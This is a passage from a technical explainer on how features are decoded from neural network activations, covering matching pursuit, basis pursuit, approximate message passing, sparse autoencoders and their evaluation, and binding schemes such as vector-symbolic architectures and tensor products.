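Linear classifiers also cannot reliably detect some features. In the three-dimensional example, pairs of the first three features produce the activations (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), whose average is (0.667, 0.667, 0.667). Feature 4 alone produces (0.577, 0.577, 0.577), which lies between that average and the zero activation. Its linear readout therefore lies between the average readout of the pairs and the readout at zero. Any linear probe with a threshold that detects feature 4 when it is alone must also report it on at least one input where it is absent, no matter how much training data is used.

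The activation still contains the value of feature 4. If feature values cannot be negative and at most two features are active, that value is exactly √3 times the smallest of the activation's three entries. Taking a minimum is nonlinear, so no linear probe can do it.

### Repeated subtraction

Orthogonal matching pursuit uses the matched filter repeatedly:

1. Take the inner product of every feature direction with the residual, which starts as h, and select the feature with the largest absolute value.
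2. Fit the values of all the features selected so far to h by least squares.
3. Subtract the fitted features from h to get the new residual. Stop if it is close to zero or if k features have been selected, and otherwise return to step 1.

Finding 50 active features takes about 50 matched filters, or 200 billion multiplications in the million-feature layer, plus the cost of the fits.

Subtracting the strong features lets the decoder detect the weak ones. In the earlier case of 19 features at strength 1 and one at 0.2, about 1,700 inactive features had higher readings than the weak one. After the decoder finds and subtracts the 19 strong features, almost nothing is left except the weak one.

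But an early mistake can be permanent. In the three-dimensional example, the decoder first selects feature 4, which leaves a residual of (1/3, 1/3, −2/3). It then selects feature 3, whose inner product with this residual is −2/3. The least-squares fit gives feature 4 the value 1.732 and feature 3 the value −1. Together they reproduce (1, 1, 0) exactly, so the decoder stops with the wrong pair. A version that forbids negative values selects features 4, 1 and then 2, and the final fit sets feature 4 to zero, leaving the correct pair. Stopping this version after two features would still give a wrong answer.

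Researchers who work with vector-symbolic architectures call this kind of subtraction explaining away. In one version that Kleyko, Bybee and colleagues tested, the decoder estimates the symbol at every position, then decodes each position again after subtracting its estimates for all the others. This helps if most of the estimates are right, but adds noise if many are wrong. Another version therefore subtracts the most confident estimate first, measuring confidence by the gap between the best and second-best match.

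In *Decoding Superpositions of Bound Symbols Represented by Distributed Representations*, Hersche, Opala and colleagues measured how much wrong guesses hurt decoding. They bundled pairs of symbols, drawn from 12,100 possible pairs, into vectors of length 256 and counted how many pairs a bundle could hold while accuracy stayed above 99 percent. A decoder built on a resonator network, a search method for bound pairs, could handle only one pair when it made one subtraction per pair, so it could not decode a bundle. Allowing twice as many steps raised the limit to five pairs. Making four guesses in parallel at each step and subtracting only the most promising one raised it to eight.

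How well subtraction works also depends on how unequal the feature values are. Vompa compared it with iterative hard thresholding, which uses the residual to correct all the estimates together and then keeps the k largest. Both decoders ran inside sparse autoencoders and used the same amount of compute. When Vompa replaced activations in the language model Qwen3-4B with the reconstructions, the model's loss increased by 0.041 with subtraction, 0.132 with iterative hard thresholding and 0.100 with an ordinary one-step encoder. In the vision model CLIP, subtraction and iterative hard thresholding were close, at 0.020 and 0.026. Vompa attributes the larger gap in the language model to a few very large feature values, which subtraction removes first. However, each autoencoder had learned its own codebook, so the differences may not come from the decoders alone.

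### Basis pursuit

Basis pursuit estimates all the features together rather than one at a time. Ideally, a decoder would find the explanation of h with the fewest active features. Candes and Tao note that this problem is NP-hard in general, and that the obvious method is to search through every subset of features. Basis pursuit instead finds the f with the smallest ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute values of its entries) among all those with Wf = h. This is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently.

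In the three-dimensional example, the first three directions add up to √3 times the fourth. Every exact explanation of (1, 1, 0) therefore has the form

f = (1 + t, 1 + t, t, −√3t)

for some number t. The true values correspond to t = 0, where the ℓ1 norm is 2. Matching pursuit's answer corresponds to t = −1, where it is 2.73. The norm rises as t moves away from zero in either direction, so basis pursuit returns the true values.

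Candes and Tao also give a way to prove such a result without comparing every explanation. If the active features' directions are linearly independent, it is enough to find one vector v whose inner product is 1 with the direction of each feature that has a positive value, −1 with the direction of each feature that has a negative value, and strictly between −1 and 1 with every other direction. Here v = (1, 1, −1/2) works, with inner products of 1, 1, −0.5 and 0.87. These conditions depend only on the signs of the feature values, so basis pursuit succeeds whenever features 1 and 2 are the only active ones and both are positive.

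However, the explanation with the smallest ℓ1 norm isn't always the true one. If the true values had been −1 for feature 3 and 1.732 for feature 4, the activation would still have been (1, 1, 0), but matching pursuit would have been right and basis pursuit wrong. Both explanations have two active features, so sparsity can't be used to choose between them.

We can predict this ambiguity from the code's minimum distance. The codewords are the vectors x for which Wx = 0, which here are the multiples of (1, 1, 1, −√3). The nonzero codewords each have four nonzero entries, so the minimum distance is 4. An explanation that uses k features is guaranteed to be unique only if the minimum distance exceeds 2k, which here requires k = 1. The minimum distance is also the size of the smallest linearly dependent set of feature directions. If we write Wx = 0 as a weighted sum of these directions and move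 half of the terms to the other side, we get two explanations of the same activation, one using features 1 and 2 and the other using features 3 and 4.

Knowing the signs of the feature values can remove the ambiguity. If the values cannot be negative, feature 3 requires t to be at least zero and feature 4 requires it to be at most zero, so t must be zero and only the true explanation remains. Finding the smallest dependent set is usually impractical for large codebooks. Tropp's *Greed is Good* gives a different condition under which both orthogonal matching pursuit and basis pursuit find the sparsest explanation, and codebooks with sufficiently small overlaps satisfy it.

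Real activations contain noise, so analysts usually allow some misfit and minimise

½‖h − Wf‖² + λ‖f‖₁,

where a larger λ gives a sparser answer. A simple algorithm, called iterative soft thresholding, starts from f = 0. It applies the matched filter to the residual, adds a multiple of the result to the current estimate, then moves every value towards zero by a fixed amount and sets the smallest ones to exactly zero. It repeats these steps until the estimate settles. FISTA is a faster version.

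Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tested whether a stronger decoder, FISTA, handles unfamiliar combinations of features better. They simulated activations with between 50 and 10,000 features and trained classifiers to tell whether one chosen feature's value exceeded 0.5, then tested them on combinations that never occurred in training. A classifier on the values that FISTA recovered with the true codebook was about 97 percent accurate for every number of features. A linear probe on the activations was about 83 percent accurate in the simulations with up to 500 features. A probe can do well in training by relying on another feature that always accompanies the chosen one, and then fail when only one of the two is present.

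### Approximate message passing

Linear programs become slow for large codebooks. Iterative soft thresholding is much faster, but it fails at lower numbers of active features. Donoho, Maleki and Montanari (2009), in *Message Passing Algorithms for Compressed Sensing*, closed this gap by adding one term to the residual:

new residual = h − Wf + (s/d) × previous residual,

where f is the current estimate and s is the number of nonzero values in it. The resulting algorithm is called approximate message passing.

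It treats interference as noise. With a random codebook, the matched filter returns the true values plus errors that look like independent random noise. Most features are inactive, so thresholding removes much of this noise. The next round has less interference because it comes only from the estimate's remaining errors. This argument fails for ordinary iterative thresholding because, after the first round, the errors in the estimate depend on the same codebook that produces the interference. The added term compensates for that dependence. Each round takes about as much computation as two matched filters.

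In experiments with 1,000 features in random directions, approximate message passing succeeded and failed under the same conditions as linear programming. Donoho and colleagues derived a formula for the boundary between success and failure in large noiseless problems. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, it puts the boundary at about 370 active features if values can have either sign, and about 420 if they cannot be negative. A threshold on the matched filter was already failing at 100. The boundary doesn't depend on the strengths of the features, although with noise, weak features would be lost first.

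Sparse superposition codes, which are used for communication, rely on the same principle. The sender divides the codebook into sections and transmits the sum of one column from each. *Capacity-achieving Sparse Superposition Codes via Approximate Message Passing Decoding* (2015) shows that these codes can reach channel capacity, the highest rate of reliable communication over a noisy channel. A VSA sequence has the same form, with a section for each position and, within each section, a column for each possible symbol.

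For these sequences, the choice of decoder can more than double the recoverable information. *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017) found a maximum of about 0.5 bits per neuron with a simple readout. Stronger decoders had previously reached at most 1.20 bits per dimension with a small alphabet and 0.60 with a larger one. Kleyko and colleagues raised these figures to 1.40 and 1.26 by combining sparse optimisation with repeated subtraction.

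### Collisions

No decoder can separate two inputs that produce the same activation. The simplest case is the three directions at 120 degrees in a plane. They cancel when all three features are equally active, so the values (2, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0) produce the same activation. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that if a question has different answers for two such inputs, its answer is not a function of the activation.

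A collision, where two inputs produce the same activation, matters only if both inputs occur. If values cannot be negative and the three features are never all active together, every activation has exactly one explanation. With two features active at strength 1, the ReLU decoder returned half their true values, but a decoder that solves for the pair recovers them exactly. An analyst who tests a decoder on artificial combinations may find failures that never occur on the network's real inputs.

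### Information present and information used

A strong decoder is the right tool for finding out what information an activation contains. It can mislead an analyst who wants to explain what the network does, because it may recover information that the next layer's weights and nonlinearity cannot extract.

Feature 4 in the three-dimensional example shows the difference. The three entries contain enough information to tell whether feature 4 is active, but by the averaging argument, no single neuron in the next layer can be active exactly when feature 4 is. Two layers can do it, because the smaller of two numbers a and b is a − ReLU(a − b). The first layer can find the smaller of the first two entries, and the second can compare it with the third.

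Language models have many layers, so they could decode some features gradually. Vompa cites a proof that transformers, the architecture behind most language models, can perform the iterative sparse decoding described above. Language models could therefore store features too densely for a linear probe to read and still use them. Vompa adds that nobody knows how much they do this.

A strong decoder also has resources that the next layer lacks. Basis pursuit on the million-feature layer uses the whole codebook of 4.1 billion numbers. A next layer with four times as many neurons as the width, a common design in transformers, has 67 million weights for reading the activation. The next layer may not need a separate probe for every feature, though, because a later layer can use a feature without reconstructing its value accurately, as Shi and colleagues note.

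Strong decoders can also find features that aren't there. If the codebook spans the space, basis pursuit can reproduce any activation exactly, even random noise, with at most d active features, where d is the layer's width. Finding 3,000 active features in a layer of width 4,096 is therefore weak evidence that the network represents any of them. Finding 30 that reproduce the activation almost exactly is much better evidence, because so few features would rarely fit random noise that closely.

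To test whether the network uses a feature, an analyst has to change the feature's value in the activation and see whether the output changes as expected. The analyst can also use the network's mistakes to tell which decoder it resembles. If its later layers read feature 4 with a matched filter, the activation (1, 1, 0) will make the network behave as though feature 4 were active, even though basis pursuit shows that it is inactive.

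## Finding the feature directions when they are unknown

The decoders described so far all need the codebook W, but an analyst of a trained network usually has to estimate both W and the feature values from the activations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues distinguish two conditions for this to succeed, either of which can hold without the other. Each activation must have only one sparse explanation in terms of the codebook, and the activations must be varied enough to single out the codebook.

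Eavesdroppers face a similar problem when they intercept messages in an unknown error-correcting code. In most practical codes, every codeword obeys a set of parity checks, such as a rule that the first, third and fourth bits contain an even number of ones. An eavesdropper with enough undamaged messages can find all the checks by solving linear equations. If the messages are damaged, the eavesdropper looks for checks that hold more often than they would by chance.

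This method fails on activations because, when features outnumber dimensions, the activations normally span the whole space, so no linear equation holds for all of them. The analyst has to rely on sparsity instead. Each activation lies in the small subspace spanned by the directions of its k active features, and with enough of these subspaces the analyst can recover the directions. The analyst must then work out what each direction means, just as an eavesdropper who knows every codeword still doesn't know which message each one stands for.

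### When activations determine the codebook

For any invertible m × m matrix M,

Wf = (WM)(M⁻¹f),

so the codebook WM with the values M⁻¹f reproduces every activation as well as the true codebook does. For most choices of M, the values M⁻¹f are no longer sparse, and the analyst can reject them. They stay sparse if M only reorders the features, flips their signs or changes their scale. Activations can therefore determine a codebook only up to order, sign and scale. Giving every direction length 1 settles the scale, and forbidding negative values settles the sign.

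The earlier codebook of four features in three dimensions shows how sparsity can determine the rest. Its directions are the three axes and (1, 1, 1)/√3. If any two features can be active together, with values of either sign, the activations fill six planes, one for each pair. Each feature direction lies in three of these planes, and no other line does, so the analyst can find the directions by looking for lines where three planes meet. Two planes also meet along (1, 1, 0), the activation that had two equally sparse explanations. The analyst can therefore recover this codebook from the activations even though some activations remain ambiguous.

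Suppose that feature 1 occurs only with feature 2, and feature 3 only with feature 4. The activations then lie in two planes, and any two non-parallel directions in each plane can reproduce them exactly. Many codebooks fit equally well, and more data of the same kind would not narrow the choice. The classical theorems that Barin-Pacela and colleagues cite therefore require sparse data with diverse combinations of features.

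A preference for sparse explanations can also lead to the wrong codebook. For example, the true codebook might have orthogonal directions for dogs and poodles, with the poodle feature active only when the dog feature is. A text about a poodle activates both with value 1, so the values add up to 2. A codebook that replaces the poodle direction with the normalised sum of the two directions would represent the same text with one active feature of value 1.41, so a penalty on the sum of the values would be smaller. Researchers call this error feature absorption.

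Klindt and colleagues give a theoretical reason to hope for success. They argue that a network trained well enough on classification represents the variables behind its data up to a linear map, provided that the activations keep all the information about those variables. Sparse coding can then recover the variables up to their order. Shi and colleagues collect more recent results, both encouraging and discouraging. Chen and colleagues (2025) prove that a variant of the sparse autoencoder recovers features if the activations follow an assumed statistical model. Liu (2026) recovers the directions in a sum of functions, each of which depends only on the inner product of the input with one direction, even when there are more directions than dimensions. But Liu's algorithm chooses its own inputs and observes noisy outputs, whereas most methods for activations use those produced by a given set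 of texts.

Cui and colleagues (2025) solved for the best possible sparse autoencoders in certain settings and found that they recover the true features only under strict sparsity conditions. Tang and colleagues (2026) found that the training objectives of several dictionary-learning methods can leave the directions undetermined and produce absorption. Shi and colleagues note that these results concern specific models and don't imply that every trained dictionary fails. The positive theorems are no easier to apply, because nobody has shown that a language model's activations satisfy their assumptions.

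### Sparse autoencoders as decoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) estimates the codebook and the feature values together. For an activation h, it computes

f̂ = ReLU(Eh + b) and ĥ = Ŵf̂ + c,

where the encoder matrix E, the learned codebook Ŵ and the constants b and c all come from training. Training minimises the squared difference between h and ĥ plus a penalty on the values in f̂. Templeton and colleagues multiply each value in the penalty by the length of its direction, since the SAE could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the values and lengthening the directions. A unit of f̂ together with its learned direction is called a latent, which may or may not correspond to a feature of the network.

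Several variants replace the penalty with a limit on the number of active latents. TopK keeps the k largest values for each activation, and BatchTopK keeps the largest values over a whole batch, so some activations can have more active latents than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. A Matryoshka SAE must also reconstruct the activation from the first part of its dictionary alone, which encourages general features to come first.

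In all these variants, the encoder computes one linear readout per latent and then applies a threshold or keeps the largest values. An encoder with a ReLU or a fixed threshold has the same limits as the linear classifiers described earlier, so it could not reliably detect the fourth feature of the three-dimensional codebook even if training found all four directions exactly.

### The amortisation gap

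Sparse coding solves a new optimisation problem for every activation. An SAE instead trains an encoder once and reuses it for every activation, an approach statisticians call amortised inference. The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's output and the best sparse solution. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* notes that the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough, and trained well enough, to return the best solution for every activation.

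O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that an SAE's encoder cannot recover all k-sparse inputs, for k of at least 2, even when the layer is wide enough for compressed sensing to do so. The encoder computes its m readings from only d numbers, so the readings lie in a d-dimensional subspace. A function applied to each reading separately cannot recover every k-sparse input from them. An SAE may still do well on the inputs that usually occur, because the theorem is about all k-sparse inputs.

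An experiment measured the gap on generated data with 16 features in 8 dimensions and 3 features active at a time. Each method's score was the average correlation between the true feature values and the best-matching estimates. With the true codebook supplied, an encoder with a hidden layer scored nearly 10 percent higher than the SAE's encoder, and optimising the values for each activation scored higher still. When the methods also had to learn the codebook, sparse coding beat the SAE by more than 10 percent on the values and about 10 percent on the directions. The advantage was clearest where compressed sensing predicts that recovery is possible.

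O'Neill and colleagues then trained three encoders, each with 16,896 latents, on the 768-dimensional activations of one layer of GPT-2 Small. For 500 latents from each encoder, one copy of GPT-4o wrote a description and another used it to predict which texts would activate the latent. The median score was about 0.6 for both the ordinary SAE and the iterative method, and 0.83 for the encoder with a hidden layer. They attribute the iterative method's score to poor optimisation, but could not explain why the hidden-layer encoder scored so high. Its score shows that a more complex encoder need not produce less interpretable latents, which had been a common worry, but not that the latents match GPT-2's own features.

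In 2026, Barin-Pacela, Klindt and colleagues argued that the main problem with SAEs is the directions they learn, not the encoder. On artificial data, they kept an SAE's learned directions and replaced its encoder with FISTA, the iterative decoder described earlier. FISTA had handled new combinations of features well with the true codebook, but it did poorly with the SAE's directions, which were substantially wrong. Classical dictionary learning, which alternates between estimating values with FISTA and updating the directions, found better directions in small problems but also failed when there were many features. On real activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google, classical dictionary learning still beat TopK SAEs on all eight classification datasets they tried.

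*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found a large benefit from changing the encoder. For codebooks whose directions have only a few nonzero entries, it replaced the trained encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit and left the directions unchanged. With seven nonzero entries per direction, the share of the language model's performance preserved by the reconstructions rose by 0.073 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.118 for Llama-3.2-1B. These gains do not contradict the findings of Barin-Pacela and colleagues, because a better encoder can also improve reconstruction when the directions are wrong. Better reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the directions are right.

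### Autoencoders that use matching pursuit

Another response is to build a stronger decoder into the SAE and train the directions with it. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa et al., 2025) replaces the encoder with matching pursuit. Unlike the orthogonal version described earlier, this version does not refit the values it has already chosen, so after each step the residual is orthogonal to the latest direction but not necessarily to earlier ones.

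The method is designed for features arranged in a hierarchy, such as animals and particular species. The assumption is that a general feature is orthogonal to the specific features below it, while specific features at the same level may overlap. The artificial data had 11 general features, three of which had three specific features each. A specific feature could be active only when its general feature was active.

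When all the directions were orthogonal, ordinary and BatchTopK SAEs showed feature absorption, and they underestimated the value of a general feature whenever a specific one was active. The Matryoshka SAE sometimes avoided this, but it gave specific features at the same level opposing directions. The matching-pursuit SAE recovered the codebook exactly, even when features at the same level had a correlation of 0.3. At 0.6 it recovered the overlaps only partly, and at 0.9 every method did badly. The experiment tested hierarchy, but it didn't test recovery when features outnumber dimensions, because the data had 20 features in 20 dimensions.

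On four vision models, the matching-pursuit SAE explained more variance than the other SAEs did with the same number of active latents. The directions in its codebook overlapped more overall than those in the other codebooks, but the directions it selected for any one activation overlapped less. The coherence of the whole codebook would therefore be a misleading measure of the interference that occurs in practice.

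Each step of matching pursuit removes part of the residual, so allowing more steps never increases the reconstruction error. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a companion paper, contrasts this with ReLU encoders, whose error levels off. A TopK SAE's error can rise, because its directions are adapted to the number of active latents used in training. Costa and colleagues saw the same pattern in a small language model trained on children's stories. They present the method as a tool for finding hierarchical features, not as a generally better SAE, and warn that its greedy choices may be unreliable when noise is high.

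### Random directions as a control

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether the usual measures of success distinguish learned features from random ones. They began by planting features in artificial data, so they knew which features the SAEs should find. They placed 3,200 features in random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave four types of SAE the correct dictionary size and target sparsity.

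A feature counted as found if some learned direction had a cosine above 0.8 with it. When every feature was equally frequent, the TopK SAE found 99.9 percent of the 3,200 features. The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67 percent of the variance but found almost none of the features, and BatchTopK found only 3. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK found 43 percent and the other SAEs found between 7 and 9 percent, nearly all of them frequent features.

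The 67 percent figure means little here, because random directions do about as well. For a random vector in 100 dimensions, the closest 20 of 3,200 unrelated random directions explain roughly two-thirds of its squared length when their values are fitted by least squares. The test is also harder than it looks, because Donoho and colleagues' formula puts the limit of basis pursuit at about 16 active features for this layer. Even a strong decoder with the true codebook would therefore fail to recover the exact values on most inputs. The success of TopK shows that the directions can be learnable even when the exact values can't be recovered.

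Korznikov and colleagues then turned to Gemma-2-2B, where nobody knows the true features. They trained ordinary SAEs and three controls. One control kept its directions at their random starting values, and another let each direction move only as long as its cosine with the starting value stayed at 0.8 or above. The last one kept the encoder's weights random and learned only its thresholds and the directions. For BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents in layer 12, the scores were:

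| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Probing measures how accurately one or five latents can classify texts by properties such as sentiment or language, where guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing changes latent values so that, for example, the model outputs that Paris is in Japan, and checks that it still outputs the correct language for Parisians. A further test used a language model to judge how well short descriptions predicted when latents were active. The SAE with directions near their random start scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one.

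Korznikov and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that the controls match fully trained SAEs. Their headline figures use the best control for each measure, but no single control does well on every measure. Across two language models and three layers, the fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons and scored significantly higher in 41 of 60 comparisons on probing and causal editing. But the differences are small, given that researchers had treated these measures as evidence of finding true features.

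The control that stays near its random start is also not fully random, because it could still learn a great deal about the true features. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction orthogonal to that value, including a true feature's. Two random directions in this layer, which has a width of 2,304, typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the SAE's directions have practically no chance of reaching a cosine of 0.8 with an arbitrary feature, but 0.6 may be enough for probing and editing. Requiring a cosine of at least 0.95 to the starting value still allows 0.31 with an orthogonal feature, and the editing score fell only to 0.68. The SAEs with fixed random directions or a fixed random encoder are cleaner controls, and they did clearly worse at explaining variance and at editing.

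These results undermine the use of good reconstruction, easily described latents, or successful edits as evidence that an SAE has found the network's own features. With tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any property by chance. A latent can also help detect a property or change an output without being a unit of the network's computation. The results do not show that the directions of fully trained SAEs are wrong or that language models lack sparse features, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs.

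### Choices for an analyst

A single-pass encoder may be the only practical choice for hundreds of millions of tokens. The analyst can check its output by decoding a sample again with matching pursuit or FISTA, using the same learned directions. If the active latents change substantially, the encoder's output is unreliable, and it may be worth training the directions with a stronger decoder from the start. Even if the latents hardly change, the directions may be wrong.

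A larger dictionary can represent rarer features, but many of its latents may never activate. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. About 2, 35 and 65 percent of the latents, respectively, were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. Some of these could correctly represent very rare features. A latent for a feature that occurs on average once in 10 million tokens would have a 37 percent chance of appearing dead. Rare features also need a lot of training data, since a feature this rare would occur only about 50 times in 500 million tokens.

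The number of active features is unknown in a real network, and the choice of k affects which directions an SAE learns. When Korznikov and colleagues also tested TopK on a benchmark with correlated planted features, the average cosine between each true direction and the closest learned one was 0.64 with 20 active latents and 0.83 with 100. An analyst should train at several settings and see which directions persist. Matching pursuit makes k easier to vary after training, but the directions still depend on how the SAE was trained.

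Planted features are the most direct test of a method, provided they resemble the real problem. Korznikov and colleagues point out that earlier tests often had only about twice as many features as dimensions, whereas SAEs for language models commonly have 32 times as many latents as dimensions. The planted features should also differ in frequency and sometimes occur together. If an SAE fails the test, running a strong decoder with the true codebook shows how much of the failure comes from the data. Success on planted features doesn't guarantee success on a real model. TopK did best on artificial data, but on Gemma-2-2B its random controls were as competitive as those of the other SAEs.

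On real activations, the analyst can train the random controls on the same data and compare them with the SAE on every measure used to support a claim. The analyst can also train the same SAE from several random starts and compare the results. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts learn different features. If two runs reconstruct the activations equally well with different directions, the data and the training objective do not determine a unique codebook.

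## Decoding bound pairs and structures

A decoder that recovers every active feature can still miss part of what an activation represents. Suppose a picture shows a green square and a blue circle, and a layer has one feature for each colour and each shape. The activation is green + square + blue + circle. A picture of a blue square and a green circle produces the same four vectors, so the sum is the same. No decoder could tell which shape is green, even with the true codebook. Psychologists and AI researchers call this the binding problem.

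A layer could represent combinations of properties with a separate feature for each one, such as "green square". With 100 colours and 100 shapes, that takes 10,000 feature directions rather than 200, and a third property with 100 values raises the number to a million. Binding operations instead compute the vector for a combination from the vectors for its parts, so the codebook stays small and even a new combination gets its own vector.

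### Three ways to bind

Binding schemes usually pair a filler with a role. In the fraction 3/7, an example from *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), the fillers are 3 and 7 and the roles are numerator and denominator.

The tensor product, which Smolensky proposed for this purpose, multiplies every entry of the filler vector f by every entry of the role vector r to give a table of numbers, f ⊗ r. A structure is the sum of the tables for its pairs. To read the filler in one role, we multiply the summed table by a vector whose inner product is 1 with that role's vector and 0 with all the others. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) explains that this recovers the filler exactly whenever the role vectors are linearly independent. If each role vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, every filler gets its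 own column of the table. *Fully Distributed, Flexible Compositional Visual Representations via Soft Tensor Products* (2024) shows that the summed table is then just a list of fillers in separate slots.

The drawback is size. Binding two vectors of length 1,000 gives a million numbers, and binding the result to a third gives a billion. Short role vectors make the result smaller, since three roles need only three dimensions, but each level of nesting still multiplies the length.

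Vector-symbolic architectures (VSAs) keep the length fixed by compressing the table. Circular convolution adds up its entries in d groups. For vectors of length 3, the result is

(a₁b₁ + a₂b₃ + a₃b₂, a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ + a₃b₃, a₁b₃ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₁),

which uses all nine products. Elementwise multiplication keeps only the diagonal of the table, (a₁b₁, a₂b₂, a₃b₃).

| Binding operation | Length of the result | Recovering a filler |
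|---|---|---|
| Tensor product | d² | Exact if the role vectors are linearly independent |
| Circular convolution | d | Approximate, even for a single pair, unless the vectors are specially chosen |
| Elementwise multiplication of ±1 vectors | d | Exact for a single pair, approximate for a sum of pairs |

Elementwise multiplication ignores order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same product. Multiplying a vector by itself also gives a vector of all ones, which erases what the original stood for. Kleyko and colleagues avoid both problems by shuffling the entries of one vector in a fixed way before multiplying.

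### Reading one role from a record

Take random hypervectors with 1,000 entries, each +1 or −1, for three roles and three fillers, and store the record

s = colour × green + shape × square + size × large,

where × is elementwise multiplication. To find the shape, we multiply s by the hypervector for "shape", which cancels itself in the second pair:

shape × s = square + (shape × colour × green) + (shape × size × large).

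The terms in brackets behave like new random hypervectors. We score each candidate filler by its inner product with this result, divided by 1,000. "Square" scores 1 plus noise from the two bracketed terms. Each term adds the average of 1,000 random signs, which has a standard deviation of 1/√1,000, or about 0.032, so the combined noise has a standard deviation of about 0.045. An unrelated hypervector has noise from all three terms, so it scores 0 ± √(3/1,000), or about 0 ± 0.055. "Green" and "large" score no higher than unrelated hypervectors, even though both are in the record. Among a million unrelated hypervectors, the highest score would be around 0.27, so the clean-up step practically always returns "square". With k pairs, the noise grows to √(k/d), as it does in an ordinary bundle.

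Roles alone do not solve the problem of the two coloured shapes. The records for a green square (colour × green + shape × square) and a blue circle (colour × blue + shape × circle) have the same sum as the records for a blue square and a green circle. To distinguish the two cases, the encoder has to either bind each record to something that identifies its object, such as its position in the picture, or bind the properties to each other. With the second method, green × square + blue × circle differs from green × circle + blue × square, and multiplying the first sum by "green" gives "square" plus noise.

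### Factoring a product with a resonator network

Unbinding requires the analyst to know all but one of the factors. If a vector is a product a × b × c and all three are unknown, the obvious method is to try every combination. Two factors with 100 possibilities each give 10,000 combinations, as *Integer Factorization with Compositional Distributed Representations* (2022) points out, and three give a million. *Resonator networks for factoring distributed representations of data structures* (2020) introduced a method that searches many combinations together. It needs a codebook for each factor and works as follows:

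1. Start with a guess for each factor that bundles every hypervector in its codebook.
2. To update the guess for a, multiply the product by the current guesses for b and c. If those guesses were right, only a would remain.
3. Compare the result with every hypervector in the codebook for a, and add these hypervectors together, weighted by their similarity to the result.
4. Round each entry of the sum to +1 or −1, which gives the new guess for a. Update b and c in the same way, and repeat until the guesses stop changing.

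Poor guesses for two factors can improve each other. Suppose the factors a and b each come from a codebook of 100 hypervectors of length 1,000. The starting guess for b has a cosine of only about 0.08 with the correct b, so after unbinding with it, the correct a scores about 0.08 and wrong candidates score 0 ± 0.03. Weighting the candidates by these scores raises the cosine between the guess for a and the correct a to about 0.2. The guess for b improves by a similar amount, and one more round takes both cosines to about 0.5. Each round takes 200 comparisons, instead of the 10,000 needed to check every product.

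The method is not guaranteed to succeed. *Resonator Networks outperform optimization methods at solving high-dimensional vector factorization* (2019) found that it could solve much larger problems than the alternatives. However, the correct answer is less stable than in a Hopfield network, a classical associative memory, because noise in one guess spreads to the others. The guesses can also cycle forever. Hersche and colleagues use a later version that adds random noise and discards weak similarities, changes that increased the size of solvable problems by five orders of magnitude. If the vector is a sum of several products, the decoder must also subtract each one it finds, which carries the risks described earlier.

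Hersche and colleagues also trained an image network to produce such sums. Each object in a picture had one of 22 positions, 5 types, 6 sizes and 10 colours, for 6,600 possible combinations. On grids with up to nine objects, the resonator network identified 99.3 percent of the objects when it was given the number of objects and 83.6 percent when it was not. The image network used this code because the researchers fixed the codebooks and trained the weights to match them. An analyst of an ordinary network doesn't have the codebooks and doesn't know whether the network binds by multiplication.

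### Tensor products in recurrent networks

*RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (McCoy, Linzen and colleagues, 2018) tested for binding in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time. In each network, an encoder compressed up to six digits into 60 numbers, and a decoder wrote the digits out again. The hypothesis was that the encoding is a sum of digits, each bound to its position.

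To test it, they chose a set of roles, such as positions counted from the left. They then learned a vector for each digit and role, along with a linear map from the summed tensor products to the network's encodings. Finally, they replaced the encoder with this formula and left the decoder as it was. If the decoder still gave the right output, the formula had captured what the decoder needed. They also tried networks trained on other tasks:

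| Task | Positions from the left | Positions from the right | Positions from both ends | No positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the digits | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Reverse them | 0.06 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Sort them | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Alternate between the two ends | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.00 |

The numbers are the decoder's accuracy with the substituted encoder. The best roles depended on the task and the architecture. Sorting doesn't require the original order, and a formula without positions did almost as well as the others. No set of roles worked for a network that read and wrote in both directions, and for a network built around tree structures, the roles had to be positions in the tree.

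This is good evidence that each encoding is a sum of vectors, one for each digit-position pair in the sequence. It is weaker evidence of binding, because the linear map can assign any vector to each pair if the digit and role vectors have enough dimensions. In that case, the fit doesn't show that the network builds the vector for "4 in third place" from separate vectors for "4" and "third place". McCoy and colleagues found that they needed the map.

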